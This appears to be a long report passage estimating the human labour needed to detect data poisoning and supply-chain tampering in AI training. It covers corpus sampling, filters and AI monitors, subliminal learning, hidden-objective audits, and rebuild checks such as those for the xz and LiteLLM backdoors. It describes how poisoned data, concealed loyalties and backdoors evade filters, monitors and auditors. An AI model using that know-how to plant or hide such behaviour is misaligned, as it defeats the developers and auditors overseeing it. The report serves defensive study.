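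Finding one poisoned document is therefore most useful as a warning that there may be more. Reviewers can then check other documents from the same website, contractor or upload date, or search for a phrase it contains. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attacker's command always pointed to the same web address, so searching the text for that address would have found the rest. If the documents share no wording and come from unrelated sources, the developer may have to drop whole sources or delay training.

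Reviewers can then draw a fresh sample to check the clean-up. This sample takes as much reading as the first, because the documents they have already read give little evidence about poison the search missed.

### Filters and false alarms

An automatic filter can process every document, so its effectiveness depends on how much poison it misses. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that, for a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, an attacker must submit 250,000 poisoned documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 99.9% of them.

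Banerjee and Aarne assume 1,150 tokens per document. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 for their poisoned documents. At that length, the 250,000 documents would contain 420 million tokens, still only 0.00042% of the corpus. If the filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents, the attacker needs 25,000.

These numbers are within reach of a determined attacker. The machine-made Firebase pages in the Slovak corpus came to 1.4 million documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, or some 8 billion tokens, many times what the attacker needs.

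That calculation leaves out false positives, the clean documents that a filter wrongly flags. If documents average the same length as those in the Olmo 3 mix, 100 trillion tokens is about 65 billion documents, so even a very low false-positive rate would give reviewers a great deal to read.

| Good documents wrongly flagged | Documents flagged in total | Person-years to read them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 653 million | 29,000 |
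| 1 in 1,000 | 66 million | 2,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.8 million | 300 |

A developer could avoid this work by discarding everything the filter flags. Losing one good document in a thousand would hardly matter, but losing one in ten might. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many filters that do well in controlled tests discard too much good text at scale.

Discarding flagged documents unread would also discard evidence of an attack. If the filter wrongly flags one good document in a thousand and an attacker has submitted 250,000 poisoned ones, about one flagged document in 260 is poisoned. Reviewers who read 800 flagged documents at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. This would take about 64 hours, so it is reasonable to expect a developer with a good filter to do it.

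This low-effort check works only against an attacker who submits many poisoned documents so that some get past the filter. An attacker who knows what the filter misses can submit 250 documents without any being flagged. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing, which, they point out, gives filters little to detect. Their file-path trigger contained no unusual string either.

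### A 0.25% sample of Chinese web text

Much smaller samples are enough to measure pollution that is common. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much pornography, gambling and other spam Chinese training corpora contain. Scanning such corpora in full is slow. In one project the paper cites, indexing 83 terabytes of text took 99 days on a 128-core machine.

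Their method, published in August 2026, trains a tokenizer on a sample of documents. The tokenizer repeatedly merges characters that often appear next to each other, so phrases that recur across the sample become tokens. Software looks up each token with a web search, and a language model uses the results to sort the token into one of six categories, such as gambling or normal content. Adding up how often the tokens occur gives an estimate for the whole corpus.

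On a 0.25% sample, the process ran 148.4 times faster than on the full corpus and used far less memory. It recovered 76.83% of the tokens, and its estimates of how much text fell into each category had a relative error of 4.25%. Zhang and colleagues say this cuts the time to audit a terabyte of text from months to hours.

Checking the same sample would probably not reveal 250 poisoned documents. The sample would contain at least one of them 47% of the time, and even then the method would be unlikely to detect it. A phrase that appears once or twice in the sample is too rare for the tokenizer to turn into a token, so neither the web search nor the language model would process it. The tokenizer helps by surfacing frequent text, but a careful attacker would keep the trigger rare or choose one that looks normal.

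A list of suspicious phrases from one corpus would not help much with the next. Zhang and colleagues found 106,671 polluted tokens across 11 open Chinese corpora, and 96.4% of them appeared in only one. The pollution also changes quickly. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, the polluted share of tokens with at least three Chinese characters rose from 38% in the 2025 snapshot to nearly 80% in 2026. Developers would have to repeat this kind of audit for each new crawl, although computers do almost all of the work.

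### Reading the riskiest sources first

The amount of pollution also varied between the corpora, from 0.50% in WuDao to 83.38% in OSCAR. The cleaner corpora tended to rely on trusted sources or stricter filtering. This suggests reviewers could save time by reading more documents from sources where strangers can easily publish. Banerjee and Aarne similarly recommend checking data from outside suppliers more closely.

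Suppose that 5% of a corpus of 100 billion documents comes from pages that anyone can edit or websites that appeared recently, and that all 250 poisoned documents are in that part. Reviewers who recognize every poisoned document they read would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by reading a random 1.2% of that part. This would take about 2,700 person-years, compared with 53,000 for sampling the whole corpus. If the attacker has placed half of the poisoned documents elsewhere, the chance falls to 78%, and if all of them are elsewhere, it falls to zero.

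An attacker who learns the sampling plan can poison the sources that reviewers check least, so concentrating on risky sources is safe only to the extent that the others are hard to tamper with. For example, if an archive published the hash of a web crawl in 2015 and the developer's copy still matches it, nobody can have added a document to that copy since then. Reviewers could reasonably spend less time on it than on last month's crawl.

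For most of the web, a familiar source is weaker evidence that a document is clean. An attacker can edit a well-known site or buy an expired domain with a good reputation. An insider could also relabel poisoned documents as coming from a trusted source, so the system that records each document's source would have to be part of the trusted base. Reading some documents from every source would at least mean that an attacker couldn't count on any source escaping review.

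## Checking fine-tuning data that is small enough to read

Fine-tuning sets are so much smaller than pretraining corpora that people could read some of them in full. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 3.87 billion documents. The set of example answers that turns the model into a chat assistant has 2,152,112 examples, and the set that teaches it to prefer better answers has 259,922 pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). If reviewers read everything, catching a poisoned example no longer depends on the luck of sampling, only on whether they recognize it.

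### From minutes per example to person-years

Two minutes per example is a reasonable assumption for ordinary questions and answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes 3.5 million synthetic multiple-choice questions with worked answers, which average about 460 tokens. A person reading at average speed would finish one of that length in just under a minute and a half, leaving half a minute to think about it. At two minutes each, checking 52,000 examples would take about one person-year, and checking a million would take 18.5.

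Pairs of answers take longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators took an average of 419 seconds to read a difficult question and two long answers and choose the better one. Marking the passages they liked or disliked and giving reasons added only 36 seconds, so reviewers looking for tampering could probably note what bothered them in little extra time.

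The table applies these two speeds to the Olmo 3 sets and to the data for its predecessor OLMo 2, which *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reused. It also includes Alpaca, a small public set still used in experiments such as *Phantom Transfer*.

| Data | Items | Time per item | Person-years, one reader | Person-years, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 2 minutes | 1.0 | 1.9 |
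| OLMo 2 examples | 866,138 | 2 minutes | 16 | 32 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 378,301 | 7 minutes | 24 | 49 |
| Olmo 3 examples | 2,152,112 | 2 minutes | 40 | 80 |
| Olmo 3 pairs | 259,922 | 7 minutes | 17 | 34 |

Reading both Olmo 3 sets once would therefore take about 57 person-years, compared with 173,000 for the pretraining mix. A large company could hire enough people to read both sets in a few months.

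The estimate depends heavily on how fast people review examples. *Learning What Matters* (2025) uses a figure of 10.3 seconds for a crowdworker to annotate an image with four or five questions and answers. At that speed, the Olmo 3 examples would take 3.4 person-years to check, while at the speed of CH-Wang's annotators they would take 139. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people needed one to two hours to label 100 short examples of the word "they", a speed at which the Olmo 3 examples would take 12 to 24 person-years. But all these annotators had a specific question to answer. A reviewer who doesn't know what the tampering looks like has a harder task, so two minutes per example is more likely to be too short than too long.

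Reviewers could start where outsiders had the most influence. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives a partial breakdown of the Olmo 3 examples, with 302,406 from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Reading those would take 5.6 person-years. Starting there would do little against an insider, who could alter examples in any category.

Transcripts used to train agents are much longer. *OriGent* (2026) describes a set of only 8,447 transcripts in which a model works on hardware-design tasks, but a single transcript can run to 300 turns. Reading them all would take 282 hours at two minutes each, or 4.7 person-years if a careful reading took an hour. The developers exclude some turns from the training signal but leave them in the transcript as context. A reviewer can't skip those turns, because a backdoor's trigger could be in one of them.

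The largest fine-tuning datasets are too large to read in full. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA describes an experimental fine-tuning run on about 33 billion tokens of mostly agentic data. If none of the text repeats, reading it once would take about 960 person-years.

### Pay and agreement

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the smaller sets. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of crowdworkers' labour at $1.30 to $1.55 per preference example. At $1.30 each, labels for all the Olmo 3 examples would cost $2.8 million. Simple judgments cost less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that labels on 5,000 TikTok comments cost $416, or about eight cents each.

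However, crowdworkers are not trusted reviewers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* reports paying about $41 per 100 examples, or $93 per 100 usable ones, because more than half of the answers were discarded. That kind of screening can remove careless workers, but it would not remove a careful worker whom an attacker had paid to overlook tampering.

Even conscientious readers notice different things. CH-Wang's annotators agreed only moderately about which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They hardly agreed on which exact passages to mark. Nobody had asked them to mark every fault, so this was not a failure in that study, but a search for tampering depends on someone noticing the one passage that matters. If two readers each recognize half of the poisoned examples independently, together they catch three-quarters. They will catch fewer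 if the same disguise fools them both.

An AI system could write a first assessment of each example for people to check. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), this took 24 hours, compared with an estimated 69 hours by hand. The same proportional saving would cut the time needed to read the Olmo 3 examples from 40 person-years to 14. But a compromised AI system could assess poisoned examples as harmless, and a reviewer with 40 seconds per example would probably accept most of its assessments.

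### What an AI monitor found in poisoned chat data

People could save more work by reading only what an AI monitor flags. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, mixed ordinary WildChat data with poisoned conversations in which the assistant encouraged users to take extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician. They then drew 100 random transcripts from each mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

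| Share of data poisoned | Transcripts rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor found poison in every mix, but its precision fell from 71% to 33% because the poison became rarer while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 2%. Two harmless transcripts received the top rating each time. The samples would have contained about 12, six and three poisoned transcripts on average, which suggests that the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them.

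These numbers are too small to support a firm estimate, but they give a rough idea of the labour involved. A false-alarm rate of 2% on the Olmo 3 examples would produce 43,000 flagged examples. One person could read those in about 1,400 hours, or 0.8 person-years, compared with 40 person-years to read the whole set. If the set contained 250 poisoned examples and the monitor caught 40% of them, about one flagged example in 430 would be poisoned. A reader who could recognize the poison would probably find one within the first 50 hours.

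The test was easy in one important respect, because the poisoned conversations openly urged people towards things like political violence. An attacker who wanted a model to favour a company's products would not need to write anything alarming. In February 2026, *Phantom Transfer* reported that some poisoned fine-tuning sets survived every data-level defence tested.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

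Reading the data can reveal tampering only if the harm is in the meaning of the text. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text whose meaning is unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a student model on strings of random numbers written by a teacher model, and found that the student could pick up the teacher's preference for owls. The effect nearly disappeared when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, which has a different base model.

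Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about it, which *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) restates as follows. If the student and teacher started from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights, in expectation, towards the teacher's.

A simplified version of the argument shows why the subject of the text doesn't matter. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on the training text respond to small changes in its weights. The student starts with the weights the teacher had before that change, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which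 is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, if the product is zero, doesn't move. The text affects J, and therefore how far the student moves, but it cannot reverse the direction. If the student started from different weights, adding Δ to them need not produce the trait.

Later experiments suggest that cleaning such data by inspection is very difficult. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) compared students of two teachers that had opposite preferences and wrote only numbers. When the researchers resampled the numbers to remove an easily readable difference between the teachers' outputs, the difference between the students was 104% of its earlier size. Most of the effect came from the 12% of tokens on which the teachers' predictions diverged, and excluding those tokens from training left only 14% of it. The researchers needed both teachers to find these tokens, so a reviewer with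 only the text could not identify them.

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that adding data made the problem worse. The student's score for the teacher's trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 rows to 8.5 with 60,000. When the researchers excluded the first token in each row at which the teacher departed from the base model, the score with 60,000 rows fell only to 7.1.

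For data like this, a record of where it came from is more useful than reading it. The record would need to identify the exact weights that generated each example, any standing instructions the model had, and who started the generation run. If a million examples came from 20 runs and a reviewer spent 16 hours investigating each run, the work would take 320 hours, about a hundredth of the time needed to read every example once. The investigation can't show that the model was sound, but reviewers would know which model to examine, and which data to discard if that model turns out to be compromised.

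Much fine-tuning data now comes from models. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older models' answers in the Olmo 3 set with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. NVIDIA used DeepSeek and Kimi models to write much of the data for Nemotron 3 Super, and newer versions of both for its successor. These teacher models all have different base models from their students, which makes subliminal transfer less likely. A developer that runs an open model itself can hash the weights to check which version it is using, but with a model like GPT-4.1 it has to trust the provider about which version answered.

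The shared-base condition holds in the last stage of NVIDIA's process for Nemotron 3.5 Super. The company trains several specialized teachers from a common starting model, then trains a single student to combine their abilities. If someone had tampered with one of the teachers, the student could plausibly pick up a hidden trait along with the useful skill, so the teachers' records are the ones that most need checking.

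### A breach at a data supplier

Companies also buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whose computers they do not control. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026, a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. Mercor didn't answer specific questions about that claim.

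Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The reports describe theft and give no sign that anyone altered training data. But intruders with the right credentials might also have been able to change records. Stolen examples would also help an attacker write convincing new ones.

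Signed hashes would reveal any change to earlier deliveries, but they don't help with data that a contractor produced while intruders were in its systems. If that data contained 100,000 examples, having two people read each one would take 3.7 person-years. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into custody records that would let suppliers prove the integrity of their data. For instance, if experts signed each example before uploading it, a later change on the contractor's servers would invalidate the signature. The developer would then have to trust the experts and the experts' computers.

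Suppliers need repeated investigation because their software keeps changing. In October 2026 an attacker compromised LiteLLM again, using a key that the project had accidentally published in May and never revoked. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the malicious version was available for about two hours and that users downloaded it about 49,000 times.

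### Training environments are programs

In reinforcement learning, there may be no example answers to read. The model attempts tasks in an environment, a program that sets each task, runs the attempt and returns a reward. If an insider edits the tests in a coding environment so that solutions using a certain vulnerable package always pass, the model will learn to prefer that package, even though nobody has added a poisoned document to any dataset.

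NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super in 21 kinds of environment, which produced 1.2 million attempts, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Reading them at two minutes each would take 22 person-years, but many are far too long to read in two minutes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a limit of 48,000 tokens per attempt, later raised to 64,000. An attempt of 48,000 tokens would take two and a half hours to read, so a thousand of them would take 1.4 person-years. The model writes these attempts during training, so reviewers would have to pause the run to read them before the weights changed.

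It makes more sense to check the environments themselves, since one altered test can affect thousands of attempts. The reviewers must be able to read code, which takes longer than reading prose. Models now write some of the environments too. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), each method generated around 200 task directories and used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens to obtain 100 verified environments. Even at the speed of prose, reading that much text would take 120 to 150 hours. This kind of verification only shows that a task works, so an environment that rewards the wrong thing could still pass.

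### Auditors who could search the training data

Training data remains useful after training, when auditors have a model to compare it with. In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Other teams, given different levels of access, then tried to discover the objective. In a commentary on audits of government AI, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman report that the teams succeeded only when they had both the model's weights and its training data. The team that could only question the model failed.

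Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result doesn't show how much the data alone contributed. It does suggest that auditors who notice something odd in a model's behaviour can search the kind of tamper-proof record that Plan A provides, which takes far less time than reading every example.

How well auditing works probably depends on how the attacker planted the objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. Audits succeeded more often on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than on those that had learned it from demonstrations. Example answers in a fine-tuning set are demonstrations, so an objective planted through them may be harder for auditors to find.

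## Rebuilding software from source: Debian, Guix and the xz backdoor

Someone could read every training example and still miss tampering in the programs that turn those examples into weights. People write these programs as source code, and a compiler, which is itself a program, translates the source into the binary file that a computer runs. An attacker can alter the binary and leave the source unchanged. The classic example comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system.

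### A backdoor that is in no source code

Thompson first changed a compiler's source so that it would add a second password, which he knew, whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he also made the compiler insert both changes into the new compiler whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed the resulting binary and restored the original source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the installed binary produced a compiler that contained both changes, "with no trace in source anywhere".

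A compiler can pass on information that is missing from its source code even when nobody has tampered with it. For example, the source of a C compiler can define the symbol for a vertical tab in terms of itself, as long as an earlier version gave the character's code as 11. After that, the number is only in the compiler's binary, which copies it into the next version it compiles.

Reading all the source would therefore not reveal Thompson's backdoor, however many hours it took. Thompson warned that the same trick would work in any program that handles other programs. He said it would even work in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, where it would be "almost impossible to detect".

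Thompson tried the attack on colleagues, but accounts differ about how it ended. Schneier writes in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that the victim never noticed, even after disassembling the binaries, because the compiler had compromised the disassembler too. According to forum posts relayed in thaliaarchi's notes, *Trusting Trust*, somebody noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

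### How independent rebuilders compare hashes

With a reproducible build, outsiders can check that a binary matches its source by repeating the build with the same tools and instructions and comparing the hashes of the two binaries.

Ordinary builds are rarely reproducible. If a program stores the time of compilation, two builds a minute apart have different hashes. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps as by far the most common cause of these differences, followed by build paths, the names of the folders where the build took place. The order in which a computer lists files can also affect the result. Developers fix these problems one at a time, for example by making the build sort its files and use a date from the package's changelog.

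Debian, a widely used version of Linux, publishes a file for each official binary that lists the versions of the tools used to build it. A program called rebuilderd fetches those versions, repeats the build and compares the result with the binary that Debian distributes. There are five or six rebuilders for Debian, and Levsen, who helps run the main one, asks others to set up their own so that users don't have to trust him.

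One honest rebuilder can be enough to expose a bad binary. If an attacker alters a package on Debian's build server and persuades five of six rebuilders to report a match, the sixth will still get a different hash and publish it. Anyone can then repeat the build to check which result is correct. A dishonest rebuilder acting alone can only raise a false alarm or fail to report a mismatch.

This works only if the package normally reproduces, because otherwise nobody would notice one more mismatch. All six rebuilders also use the same compiler. If it contains Thompson's backdoor, they will all produce the same bad binary and find no mismatch.

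### Thirteen years of work on Debian

Debian began working on reproducible builds in mid-2013. Two years later, about 80% of its packages were reproducible, according to Dhole's *Reproducible builds on Debian for GSoC 2015*. By May 2026, rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in the next release, code-named forky, and 98.3% of those that run on any processor, according to Levsen. A Reproducible Builds test page gives a lower figure of 95.4% for forky because its tests vary the build conditions to find hidden causes of differences.

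Levsen counts 4,347 fixed reproducibility bugs and credits more than 170 people. One contributor's output allows a rough estimate of how long the fixes took. Lamb (2026) describes writing at least 19 reproducibility patches in May 2026, alongside other work. A full-time month is 150 hours, so each patch took him less than eight hours on average. At eight hours each, 4,347 fixes would take about 19 person-years, a third of the time needed to read both Olmo 3 fine-tuning sets once. The estimate leaves out the time spent building the tools and the time package maintainers spent reviewing patches.

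Some of this work was paid. In 2015 the Linux Foundation announced a $200,000 grant for Levsen and another Debian developer, Jérémy Bobbio, and it then extended its support to four more developers (Linux Foundation, 2016). According to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Reproducible Builds Joins Conservancy*, volunteers carried on after that funding stopped, until a foundation gave $300,000.

Debian now enforces reproducibility. In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the software that moves packages into the next release, forky, would block new packages that others can't reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. In forky's version for PC processors, 512 source packages still failed the reproducibility check, which would make them good targets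 for an attacker.

The work also has to continue after release, because old software can stop building from source. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had already reproduced once. Researchers could rebuild only 83% of them, and most of the failures happened because components the apps depended on had disappeared. Of the versions that did build, 94% were identical to the originals. Anyone who may need to check a training pipeline years later should therefore archive its components as well as its source.

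### Using a second compiler to check the first

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect Thompson's backdoor. Suppose a developer has the source of a compiler, S, and a suspect binary, A, supposedly made by compiling S with an earlier copy of the same compiler. An untampered A would be 100,000 bytes long. The developer also has T, an unrelated compiler for the same language.

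1. The developer compiles S with T. The result, X, follows the instructions in S, but T produces bulkier machine code, so X is 140,000 bytes long and doesn't match A.
2. The developer compiles S again, this time with X. The result is Y. Because X follows the same instructions as an honest A, it produces the same output from the same input. An honest A that compiles S produces another copy of A, so Y should be identical to it, all 100,000 bytes.
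3. The developer compares Y with the suspect binary. If Thompson's backdoor has made A 103,000 bytes long, the two don't match. Even a backdoor that left the length unchanged would alter some of the bytes.

In this example, the compiler compiles its own source. Wheeler's method also works when another program compiles it, but the developer must first compile that program's source with T. Wheeler proved the method correct and tried it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, the standard compiler on Linux.

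*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust* explains that T can be slow, produce code for a different processor and even be malicious in other ways, as long as it contains nothing that would affect this particular test. The defender can choose T after the attacker has acted, or write a new compiler for the purpose. The test could fail if T and A share an ancestor, because T might then have inherited the same backdoor and put it into X.

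The compilation takes no human labour, but a person has to choose T and investigate any mismatch. Passing the test shows only that the binary corresponds to S. Wheeler cites a Microsoft compiler that in 2016 was quietly inserting usage-reporting calls into the programs it compiled. If a compiler's source contained instructions to do this, the binary would still match, and someone would have to read the source to find them.

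### Building everything from 357 bytes

Developers can also avoid starting with a large compiler binary. In 2023, *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reported that Guix, another Linux distribution, could build more than 22,000 packages starting from hex0, a 357-byte program that turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its source consists of those digits with explanatory comments, so a reader can compare the source and the binary byte by byte. At an assumed minute per byte, this takes about six hours, and dozens of people who don't know each other could each do it.

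Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, until the chain reaches a simple C compiler. That compiler builds Mes, an interpreter and compiler whose core is about 5,000 lines of C. Mes builds TinyCC, and TinyCC builds a very old version of GCC, which leads to newer versions. People still have to read the source at every step, but no unexplained compiler binary remains in which Thompson's backdoor could survive.

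However, the trusted base is much larger than the 357-byte seed. A program of about 25 megabytes directs the early builds, and Guix's developers had not yet found a way to remove it. They also listed the Linux kernel, which controls the machine during the build, as an unsolved problem. The processor and its firmware (the software built into hardware) have to be sound too. Reading the seed also requires a program to display it, and Schneier's account of the rigged disassembler suggests using several unrelated programs and machines.

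### What the xz attackers put where

In March 2024, a developer found a backdoor in xz, a compression program that most Linux distributions use to unpack other software. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) recounts how someone using the name Jia Tan had spent three years gaining the trust of xz's maintainer. Jia Tan gained permission to change the public repository, where developers keep the source, and prepared the official release files.

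The attacker divided the backdoor between the repository and the release files. The repository held most of the malicious code, disguised as two damaged or compressed sample files for testing. A compression program needs such files, so nobody was likely to wonder why they were unreadable. The build script lines that unpacked this code and added it to xz's library were only in the release files, which many distributions used for their builds. On Debian and some other systems, the program that handles remote logins loads that library indirectly, so an attacker with the right key could have run any command on the machine.

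Freund found the xz backdoor through its side effects, not by rebuilding software. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) describes how he noticed that remote logins used a lot of processing power and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma and at first assumed somebody had compromised Debian's package. Most distributions had not yet shipped the bad versions in a stable release.

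A rebuild from the official release files could not have exposed the backdoor. According to Malka, xz builds reproducibly, so every honest rebuilder who started with those files would have got the same backdoored library. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) likewise states that reproducibility "does not help" when source archives are compromised. The contractor's forty poisoned question-and-answer pairs passed every hash check for a similar reason.

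Comparing the release files with the repository would have shown the added lines. But maintainers often add manuals and generated scripts to their releases, so a simple comparison raises many false alarms. Malka proposes building the program twice, once from the release files and once from the repository, and investigating any difference between the two binaries. This ignores file differences that don't affect the program.

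If his own distribution, NixOS, had used the proposal, it might still have missed the xz backdoor. Freund found that the script added the backdoor only when it detected a build of a Debian or RPM package (the format Fedora uses). An ordinary NixOS build is neither, so both builds would probably have been clean. The comparison needs to imitate the systems an attacker is likely to target. The builds would also have matched if Jia Tan had put the extra lines in the repository, although more people could have seen them there.

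NixOS used the release files because it builds xz early in its bootstrap, before it has the tools needed to build from the repository, and one of those tools depends on xz. A short chain of readable steps therefore does not protect against a malicious source file in one of them.

Later work suggests some ways to direct a reviewer's attention with less effort. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) presents Foreman, a tool that limits which files each stage of a build may open. Its developers forbade xz's compile stage from reading test files, and Foreman flagged exactly the two files that held the malicious code. The developers already knew where that code was when they wrote the rule, but keeping test files out of compilation is sensible for most projects. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 compared compiled versions of xz from before and after the attack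 and correctly labeled the changes malicious. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, labeled them benign when it worked from its own summaries.

### Rebuilding the Python packages that AI developers use

AI developers depend heavily on packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public service that distributes Python software. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) used tools from Oracle and Google to test how many popular releases outsiders could rebuild. They started with 12,180 releases and left out 1,731 that contained compiled parts, because neither tool can build those.

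| Outcome | Oracle's macaron | Google's oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuilt | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Identical to the published package | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Python source matched the published package | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Source matched and package judged equivalent | 3,588 | 4,374 |

Only about one release in nine could be rebuilt with an identical result. Most of the variation was in files that describe the package, such as the name and version of the build tool. Dietrich and White therefore wrote a program that ignores differences they consider harmless, which produced the last row of the table. The program's rules become part of the trusted base. People have reviewed them, but there is no machine-checked proof that an attacker couldn't hide something in a difference the program ignores.

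The program saves a good deal of human work. Google's tool produced 4,777 packages that didn't match exactly. Investigating them would take about 2.7 person-years, assuming an hour each. With the new program, an engineer would need to examine only the 1,167 packages judged different and the 367 whose source the researchers could not match, which would take about 0.85 person-years. Getting the remaining 4,541 releases to build at all would probably take longer, about ten person-years if each took four hours, and developers keep publishing new versions.

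Rebuilders also have to find the right source. For one release of the package freezegun, a signed record pointed to the source version that started the release process instead of the slightly later one the project published. The build succeeded, but it produced version 1.5.1, not 1.5.2.

VCAligner, a tool from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, addresses this problem by comparing file contents instead of relying on version labels. Its developers say in the July report from Reproducible Builds that labels worked for 85% of 2,984 Python packages, but that the failures left 10.3 million source changes to audit. VCAligner reduced that to under 65,000. At an assumed five minutes per change, this would cut the work from 477 person-years to three.

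### Compromised machine-learning packages

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, which affected Mercor, is the kind of tampering that rebuilding can detect. The attackers published two malicious versions that stole passwords and other credentials. Security researchers found the malicious code in the files on PyPI but not in the project's public source, according to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials*. An honest rebuild from that source would have produced a different package.

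*backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) reports that the attackers apparently got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) reports that just installing version 1.82.8 triggered the malicious code, and that PyPI quarantined the package within a few hours. As with xz, the attacker's own mistake exposed the attack. The security company Trend Micro says that people discovered it because a bug in the malware crashed their machines.

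To prevent harm, a rebuilder would have had to finish before people installed the package. This seems feasible for packages that rebuild at all, since Dietrich and White ran both tools on 10,449 releases in about 24 days on a single computer, or a little over three minutes per release. But both tools failed on versions of LiteLLM itself. Google's didn't support the package's build system when tried on a later version, and Oracle's failed on another version because a required component was unavailable. Somebody would have to fix such failures in advance, and users would have to wait for the rebuild result before installing.

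PyPI (2026) distinguishes this kind of attack from most malware on its service, which arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. Dietrich and White describe two earlier attacks on machine-learning software. In one of them, in 2024, an attacker hijacked the automated release process of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and added a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Rebuilding the package from clean source on a separate system could have exposed this attack too.

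In the other case, in 2022, test versions of PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, needed a package called torchtriton. An attacker put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, and users' machines downloaded it instead of the intended one. Rebuilding the malicious package from its source might have produced a perfect match, so a rebuild could have missed the attack. Users needed a provenance check, such as comparing the package's hash with the one PyTorch's developers had approved.

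### PyTorch and the closed software below it

Anyone can compile PyTorch, because its source is public. *The challenge of reproducible ML* (2021) did so to compare versions with and without particular bugs. Building a version that runs on graphics processors required NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit but not a graphics processor. Reproducing the published binary bit for bit is harder, because a rebuilder must also use the same compilers, settings and toolkit version. The two tools that Dietrich and White tested don't attempt packages of this kind.

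NVIDIA publishes the source for the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel. It doesn't publish the source for the rest of the driver, the firmware or the main mathematical libraries that PyTorch calls during training. Outsiders can't rebuild these parts or check them with a second compiler, because both require the source.

| Part of an AI system | What an outsider can do today |
|---|---|
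| Linux tools and libraries in Debian | Rebuild about 97% of packages and compare hashes |
| Packages written only in Python | Rebuild roughly 57% to 68% of popular releases, though few are identical |
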